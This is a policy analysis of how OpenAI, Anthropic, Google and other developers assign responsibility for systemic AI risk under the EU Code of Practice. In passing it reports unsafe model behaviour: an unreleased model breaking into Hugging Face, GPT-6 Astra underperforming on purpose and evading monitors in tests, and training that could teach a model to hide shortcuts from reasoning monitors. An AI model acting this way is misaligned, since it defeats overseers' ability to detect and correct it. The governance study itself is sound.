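The chief executive is in effect the owner of systemic risk, though neither framework says so, because the chief executive accepts the remaining risk, decides on deployment and provides the resources for safeguards. A chief executive also runs research and product development, as the ownership condition requires. The option to designate someone else is a weakness, because OpenAI would no longer meet the condition if the chief executive handed these decisions to a head of safety who ran neither research nor products.

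The condition also requires executives to pass parts of their responsibility to operational managers. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions heads of safety and security, but only as people who may propose updates. The risk owner is also responsible for serious incidents, but the framework refers to a response plan and "response teams" without naming anyone in charge.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is better evidence that the company has given responsibility to operational staff. OpenAI's monitoring system watches models during training and testing, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They evidently have the authority to do so without waiting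 for the chief executive. But this rule comes from an August 2026 blog post, and OpenAI could change it without amending either framework.

The Safety Advisory Group handles most of what the Code calls support and monitoring. It reviews the evidence on capabilities, assesses the remaining risk and checks that the company follows the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls part of this work "overseeing", but that part can't count as oversight under the Code because the group answers to the executive it would have to oversee.

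The group does not meet the support and monitoring condition either, because the task must belong to an executive with no research or product role. A suitable chair could meet this requirement, but the role is supposed to rotate, so OpenAI might not meet the condition every year. The Chief Compliance Officer or the General Counsel would be a more stable choice, if that officer sits on the executive body. OpenAI may have named one of them in its full Framework, with the advisory group in support. That would probably be enough for the presumption, though an officer with no say over who sits on the group might struggle to get independent advice.

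The assurance role is harder to find. OpenAI describes four activities that come close:

- Ongoing legal and compliance reviews check that the risk management functions follow the Frontier Governance Framework. A company can follow its rules perfectly even if the rules are inadequate, so this is only part of the job.
- The annual Framework assessment does consider whether the rules are adequate. But the legal department, which decides what updates the document needs, also chooses what to take into account in the assessment, so it would partly be judging its own work.
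- Outside audits and certifications cover information security, including the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They do not cover how the company decides whether a model is safe to release.
- Outside experts may test models or advise the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI only promises that it "may" use them.

OpenAI doesn't say that any of these activities leads to a report to the Irish board or the Safety and Security Committee on whether it manages systemic risk adequately. An internal audit department may do this work without OpenAI disclosing it. If the full Framework doesn't assign the work to anyone either, OpenAI has failed to meet the basic duty and doesn't qualify for the presumption.

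OpenAI probably could not use the easier rule that lets a small company's board assess risk management itself. Its Irish subsidiary may have few employees, but the EU's usual definition of a small company also counts the staff and turnover of linked companies.

### Whether the Irish board fits the oversight condition

The oversight condition calls for a specific committee of the supervisory body or a suitable independent body. The argument that OpenAI meets this condition starts with the AI Act, which places its duties on the provider. If OpenAI Ireland is the provider, its board is the natural place to look for oversight. A committee is meant to ensure that a few directors give systemic risk proper attention, because the full board of a large company has many other things to discuss. A subsidiary's board may already be small enough to work like a committee, in which case requiring, for example,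 three directors to form a committee of two would achieve little.

This is a good argument that the arrangement is reasonable, but a weaker one that it meets the condition, which requires a committee and relaxes that requirement only for smaller companies. The Irish board is also hard to count as an independent body, since it is the provider's own board.

The board's independence also depends on who its directors are. The Frontier Governance Framework does not name them, give their number or state whether any of them works outside the OpenAI group. Ireland's public company register should list their names, but that would not show how independent they are in practice. If most of them are OpenAI managers, the board is hardly a supervisory body, because they would be overseeing their own superiors' decisions.

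The Safety and Security Committee looks more like what the condition describes, because it is a specific committee of a board, deals with safety, and can demand information from the chief executive. But it belongs to a different legal entity. The Commission's list of signatories gives only the name "OpenAI", without specifying a company. If the signatory is the whole group, the committee is a natural overseer, and it is odd that OpenAI chose the Irish board. If the signatory is OpenAI Ireland, the committee could still qualify as an independent body, provided its members are independent enough of the executives. OpenAI would have to give the committee that task, though, and has publicly promised only to show it material updates.

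Judging by what it has published, OpenAI probably does not meet the oversight condition. This would be easy to fix. The Irish board could create a committee, or OpenAI could name the Safety and Security Committee as a second overseer for EU purposes. Until then, OpenAI can try to show directly that the current arrangement suits its structure. That would depend on what the Irish directors can actually do.

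### Whether directors in Ireland can oversee decisions in San Francisco

Non-executive directors often live far from the companies they oversee, so distance alone is not a serious objection. Because OpenAI Ireland is the provider in the EU, its directors could also in principle refuse to put a model on the EU market, wherever OpenAI trained it. This power is potentially strong, since even the possibility of losing EU customers would give the chief executive a reason to answer the directors' questions.

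To use that power well, the directors need to know about problems in time, but in Appendix B it is the Safety and Security Committee that has the right to demand reports from leadership. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Irish directors receive the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, or whether they see them before a launch. OpenAI promises to update the Irish board on material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, but not on changes to the Preparedness Framework, which sets the rules on who decides. The chief executive could weaken the advisory group, and the Irish board might not learn of it from these updates.

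The directors' independence is also limited. A parent company can normally replace the directors of a subsidiary it owns, so an Irish board that blocked a launch might not stay in office long. The directors have good reason to resist the parent, because they owe duties to their own company and OpenAI Ireland could face a fine under the AI Act, but doing so would take unusual determination.

Refusing a launch also does nothing about dangers that arise before it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an Irish veto over EU sales would not have prevented the incident. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models in internal use only where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. During training, the people who can stop a dangerous activity are the teams that receive the alarms, the chief executive, and the board, which can overrule the chief executive.

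The Irish board could still provide useful oversight if it received the same reports as the Safety and Security Committee, early enough to act on them, and had a recognised right to delay an EU launch. Otherwise, its role would be largely formal. The AI Office could check whether the board meets these conditions by asking for its minutes and the papers its directors received before a major release.

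### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good test of the arrangement because Astra was the first model the company classed as Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

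A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The evidence on Astra was strong but not entirely consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

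Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for weighing such evidence. OpenAI chose the stricter classification, which meant more work and delay before release. That choice probably also determined the EU classification, because the definition of Critical is almost identical to that of the top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

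The decision on safeguards was more difficult. OpenAI guards against unauthorised actions by Astra partly with a system that monitors the model's written reasoning and actions. Yet its own tests found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without detection, and it could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested the model, had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability in agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools.

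OpenAI had reasonable answers. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which the company had told Astra to misbehave, and in other tests Astra respected security limits more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. But an executive responsible for monitoring who had no stake in the launch might have asked to delay it until the government tests were finished. Someone providing assurance could have told the board whether the company had allowed enough time for outside testing overall.

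According to OpenAI's system card, the confidential Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. This account matches steps 3 to 5 of the procedure, but it does not identify who in the leadership decided. It also does not mention the Safety and Security Committee or the Irish board, though both may have reviewed the decision.

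In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and promised to revise it. Astra came out about two weeks later, apparently with the April 2025 version still in force. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a firm promise, and it had introduced many new safeguards by the time of the release. But an active overseer would have had good reason to ask why OpenAI released its first Critical model before the rules for such models were ready.

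The AI Office is in a better position to learn who took part. Astra's Model Report should describe how OpenAI decided to proceed. If the Irish directors exercised oversight before the EU launch, OpenAI should be able to produce a record of it.

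## How Anthropic assigns responsibility

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about who is responsible for what. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether to accept a risk, and its board and an independent trust review their decisions. The main weakness is the officer's position, which Anthropic gave in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Under the four conditions, an executive who runs research may own systemic risk but may not monitor it. Anthropic also has not named an auditor.

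### Two documents, and no label for the EU

The roles come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that the company first published in September 2023. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

In December 2025 Anthropic added a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, because California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) was about to take effect. Anthropic said that this framework would cover "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and that the older policy would stay voluntary. It updated the framework in March 2026.

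In its announcements, Anthropic doesn't label either document as the public summary of its EU Framework, whereas OpenAI states which of its documents is the summary. When Anthropic said in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it described the EU Frameworks as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy. At the end of August, weeks after the EU duties began, Anthropic (2025) still listed only that policy on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments.

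The Frontier Compliance Framework is now the better candidate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the framework's incident rules are meant to comply with the Code and the AI Act as well as Californian law. The framework's list of risks has also moved closer to the EU's. The December announcement mentioned cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed harmful manipulation, so the list covered all four of the Commission's examples of systemic risk.

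The Responsible Scaling Policy is narrower, with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. They leave out manipulation and cyber offence, even though Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities by mid-2026. The policy therefore makes clear who decides whether a model's biological risk is too high, but not who decides this for cyber risk. The same people probably decide both, since the thresholds are only the minimum that Anthropic has to assess.

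The Frontier Compliance Framework may fill this gap, because California law requires such a document to describe the company's internal governance. But when the Future of Life Institute compared the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework with Measure 8.1, it relied on the policy for who decides, monitors, audits and oversees, and on the framework only for incidents. Most of the public evidence about roles therefore comes from a policy that Anthropic wrote for its own purposes, not for the EU.

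### Who decides and who hears about it afterwards

The policy assigns duties to two people and two bodies. One of the bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), is responsible for holding Anthropic to its public-benefit mission. Its members have no financial stake in the company.

| Who | Decisions | Other duties and powers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves development and deployment decisions; settles how to interpret the policy | Oversees implementation and resources, reviews major contracts, receives reports of non-compliance, proposes policy changes |
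| Chief executive | Decides with the officer whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next | Proposes policy changes with the officer |
| Board | Approves policy changes; approves a Risk Report in one special case | Receives every Risk Report after its approval; advises on the choice of outside reviewers |
| Trust | Approves a Risk Report in the same special case; approves the choice of outside reviewers | Receives every Risk Report and regular briefings, can require an outside review, advises on policy changes |

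The main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the models on the market and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Staff experts write the draft and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make the final decision and promptly send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust.

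The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Requiring approval is a sensible safeguard, because a company could use the argument to excuse almost anything. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they control whether the board and the Trust get a vote.

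Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for each new model. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy doesn't require it to send that analysis to the board or the Trust. The officer still has to approve the deployment, but the board and the Trust might not learn the reasoning until their next briefing. This fits poorly with the EU's timing, since the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market.

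### What changed after May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, relied on safeguards that Anthropic had chosen in advance. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed stricter protections. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, the policy committed it to reducing the interim risk to an acceptable level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this approach to the original policy, in which Anthropic promised to pause if adequate protections were not ready in time.

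Version 3.0 replaced that approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and promises to follow the recommendations only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also presents the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

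The rewrite gave the chief executive and the officer more discretion. Under the old policy, they mainly had to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the matching safeguards were in place. They now also decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks, a judgment that is much harder for others to check.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account published the same day as the rewrite, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. The old promises were less binding than many people assumed, but Anthropic needs the board's approval to abandon a written promise and has to record the change publicly. It can make a generous judgement under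 a flexible rule without taking either step, unless the marginal-risk exception applies.

The new approach also fits the Code less well. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of Measure 4.2, signatories decide whether to proceed based on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. Claiming that competitors' models are just as dangerous does not establish that the risks are acceptable, so Anthropic's full EU Framework probably needs its own rule for these decisions.

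Later versions partly made up for the extra discretion by strengthening the Trust. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has been able to call for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. That version also required regular briefings. Version 3.4, however, weakened internal scrutiny. Anthropic used to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now it must share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth as reasons for the change.

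### The officer's two jobs

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer seem to own systemic risk, because they accept the risk and decide what the company does about it. This fits the ownership condition well at the most senior level, since the chief executive is responsible for research and products, and a chief science officer presumably has a large part in research.

There is less evidence that they pass some of this responsibility to operational managers, as the condition also requires. The policy mentions "internal subject matter experts" but no heads of research areas or products. In 2024, Anthropic was recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the work across teams, but a coordinator does not necessarily manage the activities that create the risk. Responsibility for serious incidents is clearer. According to the Future of Life Institute's description of the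 Frontier Compliance Framework, the security or safeguards team investigates possible incidents as "AI Incident Commander", and relevant employees receive periodic training.

Anthropic has a problem with support and monitoring. The Future of Life Institute treats the officer as the dedicated executive for this task, and several of the officer's duties fit, such as overseeing how the company carries out the policy and whether it has enough resources. But the officer also approves deployments, so if the officer is meant to be the monitor, they are checking decisions they helped to make.

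Whether the Responsible Scaling Officer falls under the Code's ban on combining monitoring with research or product work depends on who holds the post. Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took it on in October 2024. He probably still held it in early 2026, because *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewritten policy, lists the chief science officer among the people with a veto where the policy itself lists the Responsible Scaling Officer.

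The title of chief science officer does not prove that someone manages research, because the holder could advise on science while others run the laboratories. But there is a small clue in the policy that the officer has real authority over part of the business. Staff who want to report a breach must be able to go to "at least one executive who does not report to the RSO" (the officer), and Anthropic would hardly need that rule unless some executives might report to the officer. So if the officer is Anthropic's only candidate for the monitoring role, the company probably does not qualify for the presumption.

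The policy would allow a better arrangement. It describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff", so Anthropic could appoint someone from outside research. To satisfy the Code, that person would have to be an executive, although the policy does not require this. Alternatively, Anthropic could keep Kaplan as an owner of the risk and give the monitoring to another executive, such as a chief risk officer. It may have done so already in its confidential Framework.

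The present arrangement has advantages that Anthropic could also cite in its defence, but they don't replace an executive whose job is to disagree. A senior scientist understands the evidence better than most risk managers would, and the chief executive will find it hard to dismiss a co-founder's objections. Colleagues criticise the draft reports, and hundreds of employees can read the results. But employees who find a weakness have to persuade the same two people who want to know whether they can release the model.

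### The Trust as an overseer

The policy gives no role to a board risk committee. If the full board were the only overseer, Anthropic would face the same difficulty as OpenAI. But an independent body can satisfy the oversight condition in place of a committee, and the Trust is a strong candidate.

According to Anthropic, the trustees come from fields such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The trustees have less reason than an executive or a shareholder to want a quick release. They receive the Risk Reports and can ask outsiders to check them, so they don't have to rely entirely on the executives' account.

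The Trust also appoints members of Anthropic's board. After Vas Narasimhan joined as a director, Anthropic reported that the Trust's appointees made up a majority. Stockholders elect the other directors.

The Trust, rather than the chief executive or the officer, appointed most of Anthropic's directors. This matters for oversight because directors would find it hard to question someone who had appointed them.

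The Future of Life Institute notes that it is unclear whether the board and the Trust can veto a decision by the chief executive and the officer. The policy gives them a vote only in the marginal-risk case. A board can normally overrule its chief executive anyway, and trustees who disliked a series of decisions could elect different directors, though far too slowly to stop an imminent launch. But the Code's oversight role does not require a veto over each release, and the Trust has much of the information and leverage it does require.

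The remaining doubt is whether Anthropic has made the Trust responsible for overseeing all systemic risk, including manipulation and cyber offence. Anthropic promises to brief the Trust on matters related to the Risk Reports, but that is not quite the same. If the full Framework explicitly assigns this responsibility, Anthropic probably meets the oversight condition. Even if it doesn't, Anthropic has a stronger case than OpenAI.

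### Several reviews but no auditor

Anthropic has several reviews that do part of the work of assurance:

- About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. The policy restricts this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".
- Anthropic regularly reviews its own implementation of the policy, but does not identify who carries out the review or who receives the results.
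- Outside experts may review a Risk Report, including the quality of its reasoning and whether they agree with its main claims.
- Certifiers have found that Anthropic meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

The expert review comes closest to assurance, because the reviewers can conclude that Anthropic followed every procedure and still misjudged the danger. They must also be independent, so neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings, so the board and the Trust would see any serious criticism.

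But Anthropic guarantees this review only if both a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge it. Otherwise, the review happens only if the Trust requests it or Anthropic chooses to have one. The company describes the practice as an experiment because no well-established organisations do such work.

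The timing of a review limits what it can achieve for a particular model. Reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete future reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report. The delay matters less for assurance, because the purpose is to find faults in the system that would also affect the next decision.

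Anthropic has not announced a head of internal audit or anyone in a similar post. Outside reviews might count as equivalent to an audit department if one person were responsible for arranging them and for reporting to the Trust on all of the company's risk management. On the public evidence, Anthropic has assigned responsibility for parts of assurance but probably does not meet the condition.

### The unnamed EU provider

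Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not name a legal entity in its announcement about the Code, and the Commission's list of signatories gives only the name "Anthropic". The Responsible Scaling Policy assigns duties to the parent company's board and to the Trust, but none to the directors of any European subsidiary.

If the American parent is the provider, this causes little trouble because the board with the duties is the provider's own, although the AI Act also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there. If a European subsidiary is the provider, its directors are legally responsible for models that other people approve, and they would need at least access to the Risk Reports. The Trust could probably serve as overseer in either case. The AI Office must know which company it is dealing with, but outsiders can't tell from these documents which company's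 directors would be responsible for a failure.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 decision about Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful example, although the company has since released more capable models. Version 2.2 of the policy was still in force. Its AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

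On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The policy did not require this report for a model below the threshold, but when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

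This was a cautious way to handle an uncertain result, because even if the determination was wrong, Anthropic had still done much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. The announcement explains the reasoning in some detail but attributes the decision only to the company, without naming the officer or the chief executive. It also does not state whether anyone on the board or the Trust questioned the conclusion.

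Anthropic replaced the threshold in version 3.0 with a broader one for automated research, revised the definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". When a rule is this hard to apply, the outcome depends heavily on who applies it. A chief science officer is unusually well qualified to judge whether a model can do a researcher's job. But he also works for a company that would benefit greatly from such a model, and a strict reading of the threshold would slow the research he helps to lead.

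## How Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral assign responsibility

Google's safety framework once named three councils that reviewed dangerous models, but the current version names none, so outsiders can't match a particular person or body to any of the four responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon have published more than Google about who approves a release. All three companies have audit committees and internal auditors who could provide assurance, but those auditors may not examine AI models. Mistral is the hardest to assess. It probably has a model above the systemic-risk threshold, but METR's list of developers with a published safety framework did not include it.

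### Google's three councils

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three bodies:

- The AGI Safety Council belongs to Google DeepMind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In 2025 its head was Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory and its chief AGI scientist.
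- The Responsibility and Safety Council also belongs to Google DeepMind. Its chairs in 2025 were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility.
- The Trust and Compliance Council belongs to Google as a whole.

When a model reached an "alert threshold", an early warning that a dangerous capability was close, Google needed a plan for dealing with it, and one or more of the three councils had to approve that plan. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviewed how the company was implementing the framework. But Google named the councils only as examples of suitable bodies, so it never committed to a rule about which council approved what.

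Google replaced version 2.0 in September 2025 and published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 does not mention a council. Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest version in late September 2026.

According to its change log, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a description of Google's internal governance. The description takes up three sentences of the 20-page document. In it, Google states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. The description closely restates Measure 8.1 and does not identify who holds the responsibilities.

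*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, calls the framework's governance section thin for similar reasons. It points out that Google doesn't explain who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

The councils may still exist and do the same work. Google may not want to revise a public document whenever it reorganises, and the Code doesn't require it to name internal bodies in public. But in version 2.0, a council also had to approve the plan that followed an early warning. In version 3.1, Google promises to assess how close the model is to the dangerous level and to prepare a plan, but it does not mention anyone's approval. The plan may even consist of moving the alert threshold, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level still distant.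 That can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too sensitive, but a second body should check such a decision.

### Who decides under the current version

Google defines two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level is lower and covers harm that is significant but not severe. The framework's main decisions depend on these levels:

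| Decision | Who makes it, according to the public text |
|---|---|
| Whether a model has reached a level | Google, with no body specified |
| What to do after an early warning | Google, with no body specified |
| Whether the remaining risk is low enough for an external release | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Whether it is low enough for risky internal uses, such as automating AI research | The same function, but only for models at one of the levels for AI research and misalignment |
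| Whether the model's weights are secure enough | Google, with no body specified |
| Whether the framework is adequate and Google has followed it | Unspecified staff make an assessment, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review it |

The first decision, whether a model has reached any of the levels, matters most. If Google finds that it has reached none, the framework treats the model's risk as acceptable for further development and release. The public text doesn't require anyone outside the assessment to agree. The governance function becomes involved only once the assessors have found a problem, so if they miss one, a dangerous model could be released without review by the people who are supposed to judge it.

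Google sets two thresholds for AI research. The first is reached when a model has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. If a model crossed either threshold, Google would have to write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and get approval for risky internal uses, and its own recommendations call for much stronger security. Google allows itself to judge whether a threshold has been crossed partly from its own research progress, reasoning that no outsider is likely to try harder than Google to speed up its research. This is sensible, but much of the evidence then comes from researchers whose work would slow down if a threshold were crossed.

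Google had to make this judgement for its newest major model in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Both findings may well be correct, but "significant" is a matter of degree. The Code's support and monitoring role exists so that an executive outside research can question such a judgement.

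Most of the Gemini report assesses the evidence on particular dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of the first three, it has a section on independent external testing. Google therefore gives outsiders a lot of material for questioning its conclusions. However, these tests evaluate the model and don't count as assurance. The AI Office can consult the confidential Model Report to learn who weighed the results.

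Responsibility also matters before any release decision. Suppose a training team penalises a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model might then learn to keep taking shortcuts but stop writing about them.

Google's framework lists monitoring a model's written reasoning as an example of an extra safeguard for risky internal uses. A training team's mistake can therefore weaken a safeguard that another team relies on. Under the Code, the manager of the training run should share ownership of that risk, and whoever monitors the risk should hear about the mistake quickly. The public framework doesn't show who would have to report the mistake.

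Google's governance function also has a lot of freedom when it decides on a release. It may take into account that other companies' models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but requires its board and its trust to approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major role. Google's public text contains no such requirement.

### One framework for every regulator

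Google does not seem to have published a separate framework for the EU or California. The GovAI review notes this difference from OpenAI and Anthropic and tentatively welcomes it, on the grounds that separate compliance documents are unnecessary. With a single framework, readers don't have to combine a voluntary policy with a compliance document to work out who is responsible, as they do for Anthropic.

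Google doesn't label version 3.1 as the public summary of its EU Framework either, but it probably wrote it with the Code in mind. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that the company is following it. The Code has the same rule for Framework assessments. Google also retests a new version of a model if the changes could undermine its justification for accepting the risk, another idea from the Code. The framework covers all four of the Commission's examples of systemic risk, with loss of control under misalignment.

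The GovAI review notes that the document now refers to "Google", whereas earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". This could mean that decisions have moved from the laboratory to the parent company, or only that the lawyers preferred to name the company with the legal duties. If decisions have moved, the two laboratory councils may have lost influence to the Trust and Compliance Council or to other executives.

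### Google and the four responsibilities

Google's public documents don't establish that it meets any of the four conditions for the presumption. Its size and structure make candidates easy to find, but Google has not confirmed any of them.

The councils could not provide oversight if executives still run them, because the executives would be overseeing their own work. A committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be a better choice. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems. If Alphabet has assigned this committee to oversee systemic risk, Google probably meets the oversight condition. But the committee could easily focus on competition law, since it arose from an antitrust case, and the framework's phrase "corporate governance bodies" might refer only to executives.

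The natural owners of systemic risk at Google are the chief executive of Google DeepMind and the executives in charge of the products that use its models. They run the research and the business that create the risk, and they can pass responsibility to the managers of individual training runs and products. Google says it allocates responsibility "across all levels", which suggests that it has done something like this.

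Support and monitoring is harder to assign because the condition requires an executive who runs neither research nor products, although a council can do the work. Legg might not qualify, since a chief scientist usually has some authority over research. A chief operating officer might also be too close to the business. Google would be safer choosing a senior compliance or risk executive, supported by the specialists on the councils.

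Google has a good assurance process but does not name a person to run it. Its yearly review covers both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and unnamed governance bodies see the result. This is broader than OpenAI's compliance reviews, which mainly check whether staff followed the rules. However, if the safety team that wrote the framework also assesses it, the governance bodies receive a self-assessment. Google could fix this by having its internal auditors write or check the assessment.

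### What auditors could add

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have an advantage over younger AI developers in assigning responsibility. US law requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, which appoints the outside auditor, receives complaints about accounting and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Schuett (2022) found that the big technology companies also have internal audit departments.

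An established internal audit department already has much of what assurance requires. Its staff know how to request records, interview reluctant people and check months later whether managers have fixed a problem. They usually report to the audit committee, so an executive who dislikes a finding can't easily suppress it. A new audit team created only for AI safety would need years to acquire the same standing.

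These auditors could do useful work on AI models without knowing much about machine learning. For example, they could check the following:

- whether staff tested the version of the model that the company released, or an earlier one
- whether the people who approved the release had the test results before they decided
- whether the safeguards that the approval depended on were in place on launch day
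- whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing a result

They would need specialists to judge whether a test could have detected a dangerous capability. The company could recruit them or hire an outside firm.

But an audit department can't examine everything, so it plans its work around what the company considers its main risks. Much of its time goes to financial controls, fraud, security and compliance with older laws. Even a department with hundreds of auditors might never have audited model evaluations. An audit of "AI governance" might check only that every product team has filled in a form, which is of little use if the form contains the wrong questions.

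The audit committee has similar limits. Its members often come from finance and already have to review the accounts. If the committee's charter mentions "enterprise risk" or "technology risk", the company can argue that it covers systemic risk, but this argument is weak if the committee has never discussed an AI model.

Better evidence would be a report to the committee on whether the company's risk management is adequate, a record of what the directors asked for afterwards, and an audit plan that includes the company's Framework. Companies rarely publish such documents, but the AI Office can request them.

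### Microsoft and Amazon

Both companies have published frontier frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them among twelve such policies from AI developers. Both date from February 2025, before the final Code, so neither company designed its framework around the four responsibilities. The confidential versions for the AI Office may be quite different.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers advanced autonomy and help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff test a model's capabilities, add safeguards and assess the risk again. They send the results to the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, with a recommendation explaining why the remaining risk is low enough and why the benefits outweigh it. These officers or their delegates make the final decision and must also judge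 whether staff honestly tried to discover everything the model could do.

This procedure is clearer than Google's, but it fits awkwardly with the ownership condition, which requires executives who run research, products or other core business. Executives responsible for governance may run none of these. They would be well placed to monitor the risk if they were not also making the decisions to be monitored. In 2024 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, led the company's Responsible AI Council. Microsoft could divide the roles between two such people, with the technology chief as an owner of the risk and the president, whose work is mainly legal and political, as the monitor. Its public framework does not divide them. The arrangement is weaker still if a delegate makes the decision, because the delegate may not be an executive.

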